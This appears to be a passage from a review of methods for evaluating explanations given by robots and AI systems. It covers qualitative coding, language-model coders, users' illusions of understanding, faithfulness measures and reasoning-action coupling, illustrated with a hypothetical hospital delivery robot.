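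For other studies, though, McDonald and colleagues think agreement scores are unnecessary or even harmful. Labels may be just a step towards an interpretation, and two coders who read a passage differently may both have noticed something worth keeping. Someone who has spent months on a ward may understand a remark that an outside coder cannot. Pressure to agree can also make researchers less sensitive to complicated meanings. Coders can agree more easily on whether a porter mentioned the door than on whether he felt responsible for the robot, though the second question may matter more.

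Crabtree (2025) wrote *H is for human and how (not) to evaluate qualitative research* after a journal rejected one of his studies, partly because it had only five interviewees. He argues that reviewers should stop judging interpretive research by sample sizes, counts of labels or agreement scores. In his view, the findings come from a particular researcher's dealings with particular people, so there is no reason to expect another researcher to reproduce them. He wants reviewers to ask instead whether the paper describes those dealings and whether the data it presents make the findings self-evident.

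He also defends small samples. Members of a society or workplace have to learn how it works from the few people they happen to meet, so one member can often tell a researcher a great deal about how everyone does things. This argument supports some findings about the hospital. One experienced porter can probably explain who is allowed to move a bed, because every porter has to know. The argument doesn't apply to whether porters notice the bed when the robot stops, because their job doesn't require them all to notice the same things.

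Crabtree's test of self-evidence is also risky for evaluating explanations. He tells reviewers to look for unexplained gaps between the data and the findings, but not to look for reasons to doubt the results. A team that wants its robot to succeed can choose quotations that make almost any conclusion look obvious. A finding, like an explanation, can be plausible but wrong, so the search for contradicting comments is very important.

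A high agreement score would not prove that the analysis is sound, because two engineers from the hospital team could agree on every label while sharing a blind spot. Whether to report a score should depend on what the team wants to claim. If it reports that complaints about missing information fell from 40% of comments to 15%, readers need to know that different coders would have found roughly the same drop. For a claim that porters regard a stopped robot as someone else's job, quotations and a clear account of the analysis would be more informative than a kappa value.

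Researchers still disagree about how to judge interpretive research. The supplement to *Being really confidently wrong*, a study of researchers' experiences of peer review, lists 20 practices that reviewers often request but that generally do not fit such research. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines. They describe papers that combine a commitment to interpretation with expectations about coding and agreement. They also warn that the statements many interpretive researchers now include about their backgrounds can become a formality, and would prefer authors to trace how they reached their understanding.

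### Counting themes

Some researchers first interpret what people said and then count the results. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied software that had learned by trial and error to cross an on-screen grid to a green square while avoiding dangerous shapes. In three rounds, 81 online participants predicted whether the software would go up or down and gave their reasons in writing.

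After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer. One group also got a one-sentence "experiential" explanation, for instance that the other path went near dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer". Another group saw a heat map of the value the software assigned to each position, and a third saw the average values of the two paths as numbers. The last group got no explanation. At the end, participants described how the explanations had or had not helped them.

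Three of the authors read the answers several times, defined a set of labels, and each coded all the answers separately. Whenever they changed a label, all three recoded every answer. They then discussed their differences until none remained. Before these discussions, they had agreed on 81.5% of the labels for whether an explanation was useful, 76.5% of those for comments on its format, and 75.6% of those for the information participants had relied on. They did not correct these figures for chance.

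| Explanation | Answers labelled "useful" | Answers labelled "not useful" | Participants who relied on the kind of information it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 81% | 0% | 71% |
| Heat map | 32% | 37% | 21% |
| Average values | 48% | 38% | 28% |

Counting made the comparison much fairer. Nearly a third of the people who saw the heat map found it useful, so a paper that printed only their comments could have made it look like a success. Alabdulkarim and colleagues could also use the counts to compare what people wrote with what they did. In the experiential group, 86% got both of the scored predictions right, compared with 55% of those given no explanation. The experiential group's results were not statistically significantly different from those of the groups given the other two kinds of explanation.

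The counts still depend on how the coders labelled the answers. They were supposed to choose "useful" when a participant explicitly said that the explanation was useful, but one of their examples is "I understood that purple was dangerous", which doesn't mention the explanation. Another participant, in the experiential group, called the explanations "a bit too brief" and asked what made some shapes safer than others. The coders labelled this answer "unclear", though a stricter coder might have chosen "not useful". The coders had also designed the explanations, and could tell from an answer about what "feels safer" which kind the participant had seen. With only about 20 people in each group, labelling a few answers differently would noticeably change the percentages.

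The last column has a different problem. The experiential explanations mentioned coloured objects, so participants who gave colours or shapes as reasons could count as having used the explanation. But everyone could see the objects on the screen, and people who got no explanation often gave colours or shapes as reasons too. Some of the 71% might have given these reasons without the explanation.

A count can also make a small study look more exact than it is. If two of the six people in the hospital example had complained about the voice, "two of six" would be less misleading than "33%". A theme's importance does not depend on how often it comes up. Only the nurse said that she did not know about the delay, but an undelivered medicine could matter more than many complaints about wording.

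### Language models as coders

Coding comments by hand takes a long time, but language models can label hundreds in minutes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared the models' labels with people's, though none used comments about robots.

Tang and colleagues used interviews with mathematics teachers, the material most similar to the hospital team's transcripts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each interview from 0 to 2 on four topics. The best procedure combined revised instructions, examples, step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over ten attempts. Its kappa with the experts was 0.61, and it matched all four of the experts' scores in 45% of interviews. The revised instructions made the most difference. With the original instructions, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement from 69% to 63%.

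A good codebook also improved agreement in *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of conversations between users and chatbots. Six language-model coders using the codebook agreed with the author's labels with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 under an earlier set of rules. Many human teams report lower agreement, but chat transcripts are tidier than interviews recorded in a noisy corridor, and the models were compared with only one person's labels.

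Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, code texts from education, law, sociology and medicine and discuss their disagreements. The copies' agreement was always above 0.85, but their accuracy against existing labels, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the hospital team should not treat their agreement as a second opinion.

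Emerging categories are harder to check because there is no correct set to compare them with. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5.4 separately develop labels for 903 survey answers from doctoral students. They measured how similarly the people and the model grouped the answers, on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 means identical groupings. Similarity averaged 0.61 for labels, ranging from 0.35 to 0.85 across questions, and 0.54 for the broader themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study cannot show whether a second person would have matched the first more closely than GPT-5.4 did.

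A model's labels can differ from a human coder's without being worse. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators compared labels from people and from a model for the same interview passages, without knowing which were which. They often preferred the model's labels, unanimously for some passages, though they split evenly on others.

Newer models may well do better than the ones in these studies, but the hospital team would still have to check how well a model handles the team's transcripts. The team could code a few dozen passages by hand, keep them out of the model's instructions, and compare its coding with the model's. A model could also act as an extra reader, looking for passages that contradict a theme or that the researcher missed. In a side experiment in *Conduct Under Pressure*, three models read 40 conversations without seeing the author's work. They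 marked 90 of the 97 passages the author had marked, and suggested labels the author had not thought of. A model that reads only the transcript would still miss the sigh that came with the visitor's "Oh, lovely, it talks".

### What published studies leave out

Readers can judge an analysis only if the authors describe it, and many do not. Johs and colleagues examined 22 publications on explainable AI that had collected qualitative data, going back to 2000. Two publications used two methods each, so their table has 24 entries, 18 for questionnaires and six for interviews. For three of the interview entries, the authors did not say whether the interviewer followed a fixed script, a flexible one or none.

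The methods of analysis were even harder to trace. Sixteen of the 24 entries list none, and three more record only that the researchers coded the answers, not how. Readers of these studies cannot tell whether a quoted comment was typical or the most favourable one available.

None of the studies in Johs and colleagues' sample used observation or focus groups. This suggests that the researchers relied on what people reported individually and seldom checked it against what people did. Others in the field may have used these methods, since Johs and colleagues concentrated on computer science publications and did not aim to cover everything. They also left out some studies that used diaries or thinking aloud.

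Johs and colleagues recommend that AI researchers work with social scientists, so that they don't have to become experts in qualitative methods themselves. The three researchers repeated this advice in a later, broader review, *Explainable artificial intelligence and social science*. A social scientist could help the hospital team most before the interviews begin, because later analysis can't correct the bias a leading question introduces.

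Poor reporting also occurs outside explainable AI. McDonald and colleagues studied 251 papers and found that 130 did not report how many people had analysed the data. They also object to phrases such as "interview transcripts were analyzed", which leave out who did the analysis.

### A checklist for judging a study

The checklist below draws on the advice of McDonald and colleagues, Crabtree's questions for reviewers, and the gaps that Johs and colleagues found. A short paper may have good reasons to omit some of these details, but its findings deserve less weight as more of them are missing.

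| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and how did they know the researchers? | The robot's designers interviewed colleagues and do not discuss how this may have affected the answers. |
| What did participants see, and what did the researchers ask them? | The paper says only that the researchers "conducted interviews". |
| How did the researchers get from comments to themes? | Themes simply "emerged", with no labels, definitions or examples. |
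| Who coded the comments, and how did they settle disagreements? | The paper says "we" throughout, or the only coder also designed the explanations. |
| If the paper counts themes, would another coder get similar numbers? | It gives percentages for a dozen people, or no measure of agreement. |
| If a language model did the coding, who checked it? | The only check was against another model, or on passages used to write the instructions. |
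| Do the quotations support the findings? | A quotation fits a different conclusion equally well. |
| What about comments that do not fit? | Every quotation supports the same conclusion. |
| Could participants have known what the paper uses their comments to show? | The authors treat "that makes sense" as evidence that an explanation is faithful. |
| What should a designer do differently? | The authors report "valuable feedback" but no change that follows from it. |

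## When users' judgements of an explanation are wrong

A porter who says the robot's announcement made sense may be mistaken, because the announcement may be false or contain no information, or he may have misunderstood it. He could sound equally satisfied in each case, and even careful coding of his comments would carry the mistake into the results. This is the main objection to judging explanations by what people say about them. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the Spanish hospital ward described earlier.

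### Five weeks on the ward

After the co-design, Gebellí and colleagues had the robot patrol the ward around the clock for five weeks. It reported people on the floor, patients standing alone, and closed doors that should have been open. Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part in the study, only two of whom had helped to design the robot.

The researchers compared how well people believed they understood the robot (subjective understanding) with how well their beliefs matched how it works (objective understanding). Their questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after a closed-door alarm. For each answer, staff rated how sure they were from 1 to 7 and said where they had got it, such as from the tutorial, from using the robot or by guessing. The researchers converted the ratings and the test results to scales from 0 to 1. They collected 105 questionnaires,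 some just before and after a hands-on tutorial and the rest once a week.

Some questions concerned features that staff could not have learned about at the time. For instance, the tutorial covered the button for taking charge of an alarm but not how the robot detects a closed door. Nineteen people answered the questionnaire before and after the tutorial.

| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
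| Features the tutorial explained: subjective understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Features the tutorial explained: objective understanding | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Other features: subjective understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Other features: objective understanding | 0.24 | 0.30 |

All the changes except the last were statistically significant. For the features the tutorial left out, the average rating rose from about 2 to about 3.5 on the original seven-point scale. Staff were still far from certain, but they had become much more confident without a measurable gain in knowledge. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 0.20.

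Once the robot was running, staff could learn more by watching it. The only features they couldn't learn about without asking the app for an explanation were how it detected standing people and closed doors. Across 67 weekly questionnaires, people who had spent more hours logged in to the app were surer of their answers about these features (correlation 0.30) but got fewer of them right (−0.40). For the other features, confidence rose more strongly with use (0.62), but test scores hardly rose (0.10, not significant).

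Gebellí and colleagues had not expected scores to fall. They suggest that the robot worked in ways staff found counterintuitive, and that nothing corrected the staff's beliefs. For example, the robot classed a door as closed when it could find no free path into the room. A nurse who thought it looked for the door handle would be puzzled if a wheelchair in an open doorway set off the alarm. When people stop guessing at random and settle on a plausible wrong answer, their scores can drop from one in five to zero.

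Throughout the study, staff who were moderately confident in an answer often gave "I guess it" as its source.

The study has several weaknesses. Because of holidays and shift changes, a different group of about 15 people answered each week. Many of the 67 questionnaires came from the same people, but the researchers treated them as independent when calculating the correlations, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 67 different people. The test had only six questions. The two about features explained in the tutorial are, as printed, almost the same question about the same button, and the correlation of −0.40 is based on only two other questions. No group skipped the tutorial, so people may have become more confident just from seeing the questions a second time. When the researchers compared staff in their first week with staff who had worked alongside the robot for at least a month,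 none of the differences was significant.

The study is therefore good evidence that confidence can rise without knowledge, but weak evidence that using a robot makes people understand it less.

### Familiar devices and empty reasons

Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil, who named it in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. They had apparently mistaken being able to use a lock for knowing how it works. The illusion was weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, probably because people can easily tell whether they know them.

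On the ward, confidence rose over time instead of falling, perhaps because the researchers gave people a different task. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to produce an explanation and noticed the gaps, while the hospital staff only had to choose one of five answers. A porter who has watched the robot stop and start many times may feel he understands it for the same reason that people feel they understand zips. Nobody is likely to ask him to write out how it works.

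People may also accept an explanation because it has the form of one. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. The reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real one, and better than none, when there were only a few pages to copy. It didn't help when there were many.

Researchers call such reasons placebic, after placebo pills, which contain no medicine. Ehsan and colleagues note that placebic explanations can also create trust in AI systems. They cite a study by Eiband and colleagues, who tested this with 30 people and a prototype that recommended food. People who got empty explanations reported about as much trust as people who got real ones, although a study this small could easily miss a difference.

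The hospital robot could give an empty reason, such as "I have stopped because I cannot continue." The team could play this to some of the porters and the real announcement to others. If both groups call their announcement clear and helpful, the team can learn little about the content from their praise. The photocopier experiment suggests that the team should include some urgent deliveries, because porters may notice an empty reason only when the delay matters to them.

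### Reading meaning into numbers

Listeners can also find meaning in an explanation that its designers did not intend. Ehsan and colleagues showed videos of three animated robots to 96 university students taking an AI course and 83 people recruited online with no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them.

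The first robot gave reasons in ordinary language. The second just announced each move, as in "I will move right." The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible move was, and it always chose the move with the highest number. The numbers did not show why one move was better than another. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were, and had to justify each ranking in writing.

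The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements, but thought the robot that displayed them was more intelligent. Many believed the numbers would help them find faults. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. Another admitted they had no idea what this robot would do next, but thought it "seemed to know what it was doing".

People without AI training preferred the plain announcements to the numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One participant "deemed it to be intelligent" because they could not understand the numbers. People without AI training also read more into the plain announcements than the researchers had intended. Because the robot did what it announced, they took the announcements as a sign that it was working reliably.

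Some of this faith in numbers was justified, since a few students correctly guessed what the numbers meant. The participants had nothing to repair and no decision to make, and they might have become less enthusiastic about the numbers if they had tried to use them. The students all came from one course, and professional engineers may be more sceptical.

Overall, both groups liked the first robot best. But its reasons came from a separate language program designed to produce what a person might plausibly say while making the same moves. Participants therefore preferred these reasons to the numbers that had determined what the robot did.

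### Why no opinion can establish faithfulness

In the earlier example of an unfaithful explanation, a low battery stopped the robot, but a separate program gave the closed door as the reason. A porter would hear the same announcement from a robot that the door really had stopped, so he would have no reason to judge the two differently. Asking a hundred porters would not help, because they would all have the same information.

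Wachowiak and colleagues add that measuring performance cannot show whether an explanation is faithful either. Porters might open the door faster after hearing the announcement, whichever robot made it. To tell the robots apart, someone has to change the situation, for instance by opening the door to see whether the robot drives on. A porter who does this learns something about faithfulness from the robot's behaviour rather than from how convincing it sounds.

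Researchers can also look for patterns across many situations. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose two measures for software that sorts things into categories in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. In one of their examples, a program labels a photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of photographs with that explanation that get the same label. Sufficiency is the share of all photographs containing a zebra that get the label, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

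For the hospital robot, the actions take the place of the labels. Suppose its log shows 20 occasions when it found the door closed.

| What the robot did | What it announced | Occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Waited | "The door is closed." | 8 |
| Returned to the pharmacy | "The door is closed." | 2 |
| Took the side corridor | "The side corridor is clear." | 10 |

The robot gave the closed door as its explanation ten times and waited on eight of those occasions, so the explanation's consistency for waiting is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. The door was closed on all 20 occasions, so its sufficiency is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40, which means that a closed door alone was usually not enough to make the robot wait.

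Suppose a bed was blocking the side corridor on the first ten occasions. "The door is closed and a bed is blocking the side corridor" applies to those ten, and the robot waited on eight of them, so sufficiency rises to 0.80. If waiting had a lower penalty than returning on only those eight occasions, adding the lower penalty to the explanation raises sufficiency to 1. This gives the team a reason to prefer the long announcement whether or not porters like it.

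These results depend on the situations in the log. If builders blocked the side corridor for a month, the robot might wait at 80% of closed doors, and the sufficiency of "the door is closed" would double even though nobody had changed the robot. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises animals, whose explanations can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. The hospital team should therefore use a log from the building where the robot will work.

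The explanations also have to be specific enough to check. Nobody could calculate the sufficiency of "I stopped because it was safest" without knowing which other situations it applies to. The robot also has to reuse its explanations in the same words. Otherwise, someone must first group those that mean the same thing, which brings back the coding problems described earlier.

Even perfect scores can be misleading. If the robot happened to have a low battery whenever it met a closed door, the door could look like the cause when the actual cause was the low battery. Changing one thing at a time is a stronger test, as when the engineer reruns the planning software without the bed.

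### Robots that write out their reasoning

A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model may have no separate planning software to rerun, but it may write fluent reasons before it moves. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether such reasons match the robot's actions and whether changing the reasons changes the actions. They mostly used simulations and recorded driving scenes, so their results may not carry over exactly to robots in buildings.

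*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm that could write a correct plan to pick up a tin of soup but then grasp the cream cheese instead. In one set of tests on familiar tasks, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from its movements. People who judged only the plans would have given the robot top marks even on tasks it failed.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in another simulated arm, run by a model called DeepThinkVLA. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and did not noticeably move 76.1% of the time. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, since a plan can mention a grasp well before the hand reaches the object. The opposite movements are harder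 to excuse. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

Karnik and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning in 100 simulated tasks. The arm succeeded in 86% of them with the model's own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. None of the differences was significant. According to *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the model's developers had tried to tie its reasoning to its success by rewarding it for completing tasks. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), however, reports that the reasoning can steer the same model in tasks where only the language specifies the goal.

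The clearest comparison of matching and influence comes from a study of driving models. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the models' reasoning and measured how far a car's planned path moved. They also checked whether the path from the unedited reasoning ended on the side, left or right, named in the model's output. The table shows how much further the path moved, on average, after the edits than after a harmless rewording.

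| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Path ended on the side the model had named | 66 of 74 scenes (89%) | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) |
| Path change when researchers rewrote the decision | 0.26 m | 0.64 m |
| Path change when researchers deleted the reasoning | 0.67 m | under 0.01 m |
| Path change when researchers blanked the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.28 m |

Someone who compared the models' words with their paths would trust AutoVLA far more than Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA's reasoning usually agreed with its path, including in 187 of 202 scenes from a second dataset, but the content of that reasoning had little influence on the path. Giving AutoVLA a different decision moved its path less than deleting the text altogether. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to a changed decision, but the side it named predicted its path no better than chance. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, because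 a car that moves left round a parked truck and then returns to its lane could count as a mismatch.

Other tests of Alpamayo-1.5 give conflicting evidence about how much its reasoning matters. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave the model contradictory reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate, among others, in the same scene, and it planned nearly identical paths. But when Karnik and colleagues used a second model to steer its reasoning towards correct statements, collisions in 300 difficult simulated scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Perhaps the model follows text more readily when it agrees with the camera images. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues trained their own driving models and found that removing the written reasoning made little difference to the models' plans. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the driving.

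A driving model can plan better paths without giving better reasons for them. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare the reasoning of two versions of a model on 200 samples. The version with additional training often planned more accurate paths even when its reasoning was no better or did not fit the scene.

If the hospital robot ran on a model like these, porters could tell the team whether its reasons were easy to follow, and might notice when it did something different from what it had announced. The team would have to edit the reasons and watch the robot to find out whether the reasons affected its movements.

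### Questions that reveal a wrong belief

Most of the evidence about misplaced confidence counts against self-reported understanding, which includes ratings as well as interview answers, so it does not show that ratings are safer than interviews. On the hospital ward, ratings rose without any gain in knowledge. Replacing the question "Did you understand the robot?" with a seven-point scale would keep the same weakness and remove the chance to ask a follow-up question.

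In Ehsan and colleagues' study, AI students ranked the robot with the numbers as harder to understand than the one with plain announcements, but more intelligent. Their written justifications explained this mistake, as many took the numbers as a sign of a clever method even when they could not say what the numbers meant. Similarly, Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their opinion of their own understanding once they had to explain something.

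An interviewer can do this deliberately. Wachowiak and colleagues describe two useful kinds of question, taken from Doshi-Velez and Kim. One asks people to predict what the system will do in a new situation, and the other asks what would have to change for it to act differently. Researchers often score the answers, but an interviewer can also ask for the reasoning behind them. Interviewers can also have people retell the explanation in their own words.

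Suppose a porter has just heard "I have stopped because the door is closed" and called it perfectly clear. The interviewer could ask him these questions, in this order so that the mention of the side corridor comes last:

| Question | Answer that reveals a problem | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks you why the robot is standing there. What do you tell them? | "It's waiting for a nurse to sign for the medicines." | He has the wrong cause. |
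| What would happen if someone opened the door now? | "Nothing. You'd have to restart it." | He knows the cause but not that he can help. |
| If the door stayed locked, what else could get the robot moving? | "Nothing, as far as I know." | The announcement left out the bed. |
| Tomorrow the door is closed and the side corridor is empty. What will the robot do? | "Wait here, same as today." | He has turned one cause into a general rule. |

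After each answer, the interviewer can ask, "How do you know?" If the porter says he is guessing, a correct answer deserves less weight. If he says the robot told him, the team can check whether it did.

The last answer in the table is especially useful because the porter was not careless. The announcement was true and he remembered it correctly, but he assumed that a closed door always makes the robot wait, which was wrong on 12 of the 20 occasions in the log. His earlier praise had hidden this misunderstanding, which the team can fix by mentioning the side corridor.

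These questions have limits. A porter can repeat "the door is closed" word for word without understanding it, so the interviewer also needs to ask him for a prediction. But the porter can predict correctly just because he has seen the robot wait at that door every morning. The interviewer can also recognise a wrong answer only if someone has already established the right one, for instance by having the engineer rerun the robot's software. If the robot learned its behaviour, perhaps nobody knows the right answer.

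Talking to users may not expose their misunderstandings if the questions are poor. The hospital staff answered their questionnaires aloud with a researcher beside them, and their confidence still rose. It was the multiple-choice test that revealed the gap between their confidence and their understanding. None of the studies described here tested whether interviews detect more false beliefs about a robot than ratings do, so the case for interviews on this point is reasonable but indirect.

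At the end of the interview, the interviewer should tell the porter the right answers, since he may have to deal with the robot again that afternoon. Gebellí and colleagues warn that people who suddenly lose an illusion of understanding may become frustrated, distrust the robot or stop using it, so it is worth explaining to him that the announcement was incomplete and that he had not been foolish. Because the correction will change what he knows, the team will have to ask different porters if it wants to find out a month later what porters learn from the announcement alone.

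## What rating scales, prediction tests and accuracy checks add

Suppose the hospital team has interviewed a dozen porters and has two announcements it likes. To find out which works better for porters in general, it needs numbers from many people. The team could ask porters to rate each announcement, test whether they can predict what the robot will do next, time how long they take to get the robot moving again, or compare each announcement with the known reason for the stop. These measures can rank the two announcements differently.

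### Rating scales

Two robot studies from autumn 2026 used the explanation satisfaction scale, which is designed to measure how well people feel they understand a system. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced it in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The draft scale had nine statements for people to rate, such as that an explanation has enough detail, seems complete or is useful for their goals.

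To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the researchers dropped it and recalculated the results. Eight volunteers then rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. Experts had written good versions, and the researchers had written bad ones that were sparse, partly irrelevant and sometimes wrong. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

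Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, which seems to go further than their evidence supports. Specialists, not users, had judged the statements, and a scale that separates good explanations from deliberately bad ones may not separate two reasonable announcements. The statement about completeness is a particular problem for the hospital team. A porter who hears that the door is closed, and knows nothing about the bed, has no reason to think that anything is missing, so he could give the short announcement full marks for completeness.

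*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Silva and colleagues, offers a longer questionnaire. People rate 30 statements from 1 to 7, including some about whether they could follow the reasoning, use the explanation and repeat the steps themselves. Researchers reverse the ratings of negative statements, then add up all 30, so totals run from 30 to 210.

In the study that introduced the questionnaire, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions online with advice from software illustrated with photographs of a humanoid robot. Each participant got one of seven types of explanation, or none. Explanations of what would have led to a different answer scored highest, averaging 177, compared with 145 for lists of each answer's probability.

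People who got no explanations averaged 158, or about 5.3 out of 7 per statement, even though the statements included "The explanations were useful." They may have treated the advice itself as an explanation. Only the highest-scoring type of explanation scored significantly higher than no explanation. If the hospital's porters gave the announcement an average of 5 out of 7, the team could not tell whether that was good without also asking porters who had met a robot that made no announcement.

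The October 2026 study *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* used a four-legged robot guide dog that speaks as it leads someone along a hallway. Twelve people each walked with it six times and rated its explanations after each walk on an adapted version of the satisfaction scale.

| What the robot described | How often | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
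| Obstacles | Every 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | Every 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and planned route | Every 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Only the difference between the two versions that included the route was statistically significant. Ten of the participants were sighted people wearing eye masks, and only sighted participants found the more frequent descriptions excessive. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded, and they liked hearing about the same obstacle more than once. A designer who saw only the averages would probably have the robot speak every three seconds. Two people are too few to settle how often a guide robot should speak, but their comments are a good reason not to rely on an average that mostly reflects people who would never need one.

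The version with the highest average rating sometimes announced a turn that was not there. One participant noticed that the robot's words did not match its movements and was less satisfied as a result.

Asking people to choose between two explanations can reveal a preference that separate ratings miss. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that takes part in group conversations and must decide whom to address and what kind of remark to make. Twenty people watched clips of it online. Some explanations broke the robot's decision into steps, such as whether to address one person or the whole group, and others treated it as a single choice.

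The stepwise explanations averaged 3.59 on the satisfaction scale and the others 3.34, which was not a significant difference. A questionnaire the researchers wrote themselves gave a similar result. But when participants saw both explanations of the same clip side by side, they chose the stepwise one 45 times out of 80 and the other 23 times, a significant difference. In the other 12 cases they chose both or neither. Nigro and colleagues write in their abstract that people rated the stepwise explanations as more helpful, but the evidence supports only the claim that people preferred them.

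A preference does not show that either explanation is good, since people can choose the better of two poor ones. Porters would hear only one announcement at the door, so a difference they notice only in a side-by-side comparison may not matter much at work.

Some researchers have people rate the robot instead of the explanation. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), 92 people watched videos of two simulated robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. Participants rated the explaining robots as livelier and more human-like, but not as more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. The explaining robots may have seemed livelier only because they said more. If the hospital team used a similar general questionnaire,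 the long announcement might score higher for the same reason.

### Prediction tests

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two prediction tests with software that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people as earning above or below $50,000 a year.

In one test, students studied 16 of the software's decisions and predicted its decisions in new cases. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, students saw the software's decision about a case and predicted what it would decide after the researchers had altered some details, once without explanations and once with them. The software was wrong in half of the cases in the first test, so students could not do well just by working out the correct answer themselves. In the second test, half of the alterations changed the software's decision, so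 students could not do well just by assuming that it would stay the same.

Hase and Bansal tried five types of explanation with both kinds of data. Of the ten combinations, only LIME with the income data clearly improved predictions overall, raising accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Weber's participants later used LIME to look for faults. With only 32 students, the researchers could easily have missed smaller benefits. Some students also struggled to remember what they had learned when making predictions, which would be an even bigger problem for porters, who cannot look back at a spoken announcement.

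The choice of situations can determine the result of such a test. For example, the hospital robot's log records 20 closed doors. Porters who hear the short announcement might conclude that a closed door makes the robot wait, while those who hear the long one might conclude that it waits only if a bed is in the side corridor.

| Side corridor | What the robot did | Occasions | Prediction after short announcement | Prediction after long announcement |
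|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by a bed | Waited | 8 | Wait (right) | Wait (right) |
| Blocked by a bed | Returned to the pharmacy | 2 | Wait (wrong) | Wait (wrong) |
| Clear | Took the side corridor | 10 | Wait (wrong) | Take the side corridor (right) |

Porters who heard the short announcement would get 8 of the 20 right (40%), and those who heard the long one would get 18 (90%). But if the team tested only situations with a bed in the way, both groups would score 80%, and the announcements would look equally good. So the team should include situations where the two announcements lead to different predictions, and report how common those situations are on the ward.

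A prediction test is also a poor measure when the robot is hard to predict even for someone who understands it. Nigro and colleagues had their 20 participants predict whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. Accuracy was about the same with stepwise explanations, single-choice explanations and no explanations. The researchers suggest that several remarks were often plausible at once. Each participant made only two predictions with each type of explanation, so the test could have missed a real improvement.

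### How well people do the task

A nurse waiting for medicines cares more about receiving them than about whether a porter can predict what the robot will do. Researchers can measure practical results like this directly, by testing whether people do a job faster or better when the robot explains itself.

In *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), 33 people asked a robot to put a can or a bottle on one of two plates and told it to stop if it made a mistake. The researchers had programmed the robot to pick up the wrong object in some trials and choose the wrong plate in others. The robot had eyes on a screen and turned them towards whatever it was attending to. In half the trials, the eyes also showed a reflection of that object or plate. The researchers did not tell participants what the eyes were for.

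With the reflections, people stopped the robot 0.85 seconds earlier on average, after 9.47 seconds instead of 10.32. They also felt much better informed about what the robot was processing, with an average rating of 4.9 compared with 3.42. The stop times alone may understate how much the reflections told people. Krüger and colleagues observed that most participants seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate early on, but waited for its arm to move before saying anything. A few stopped it about ten seconds earlier than the rest. The researchers think that people may have been unsure whether the robot was about to act or just looking around. If so, a designer should make the robot's intention clearer, because making the reflections easier to see would not help much.

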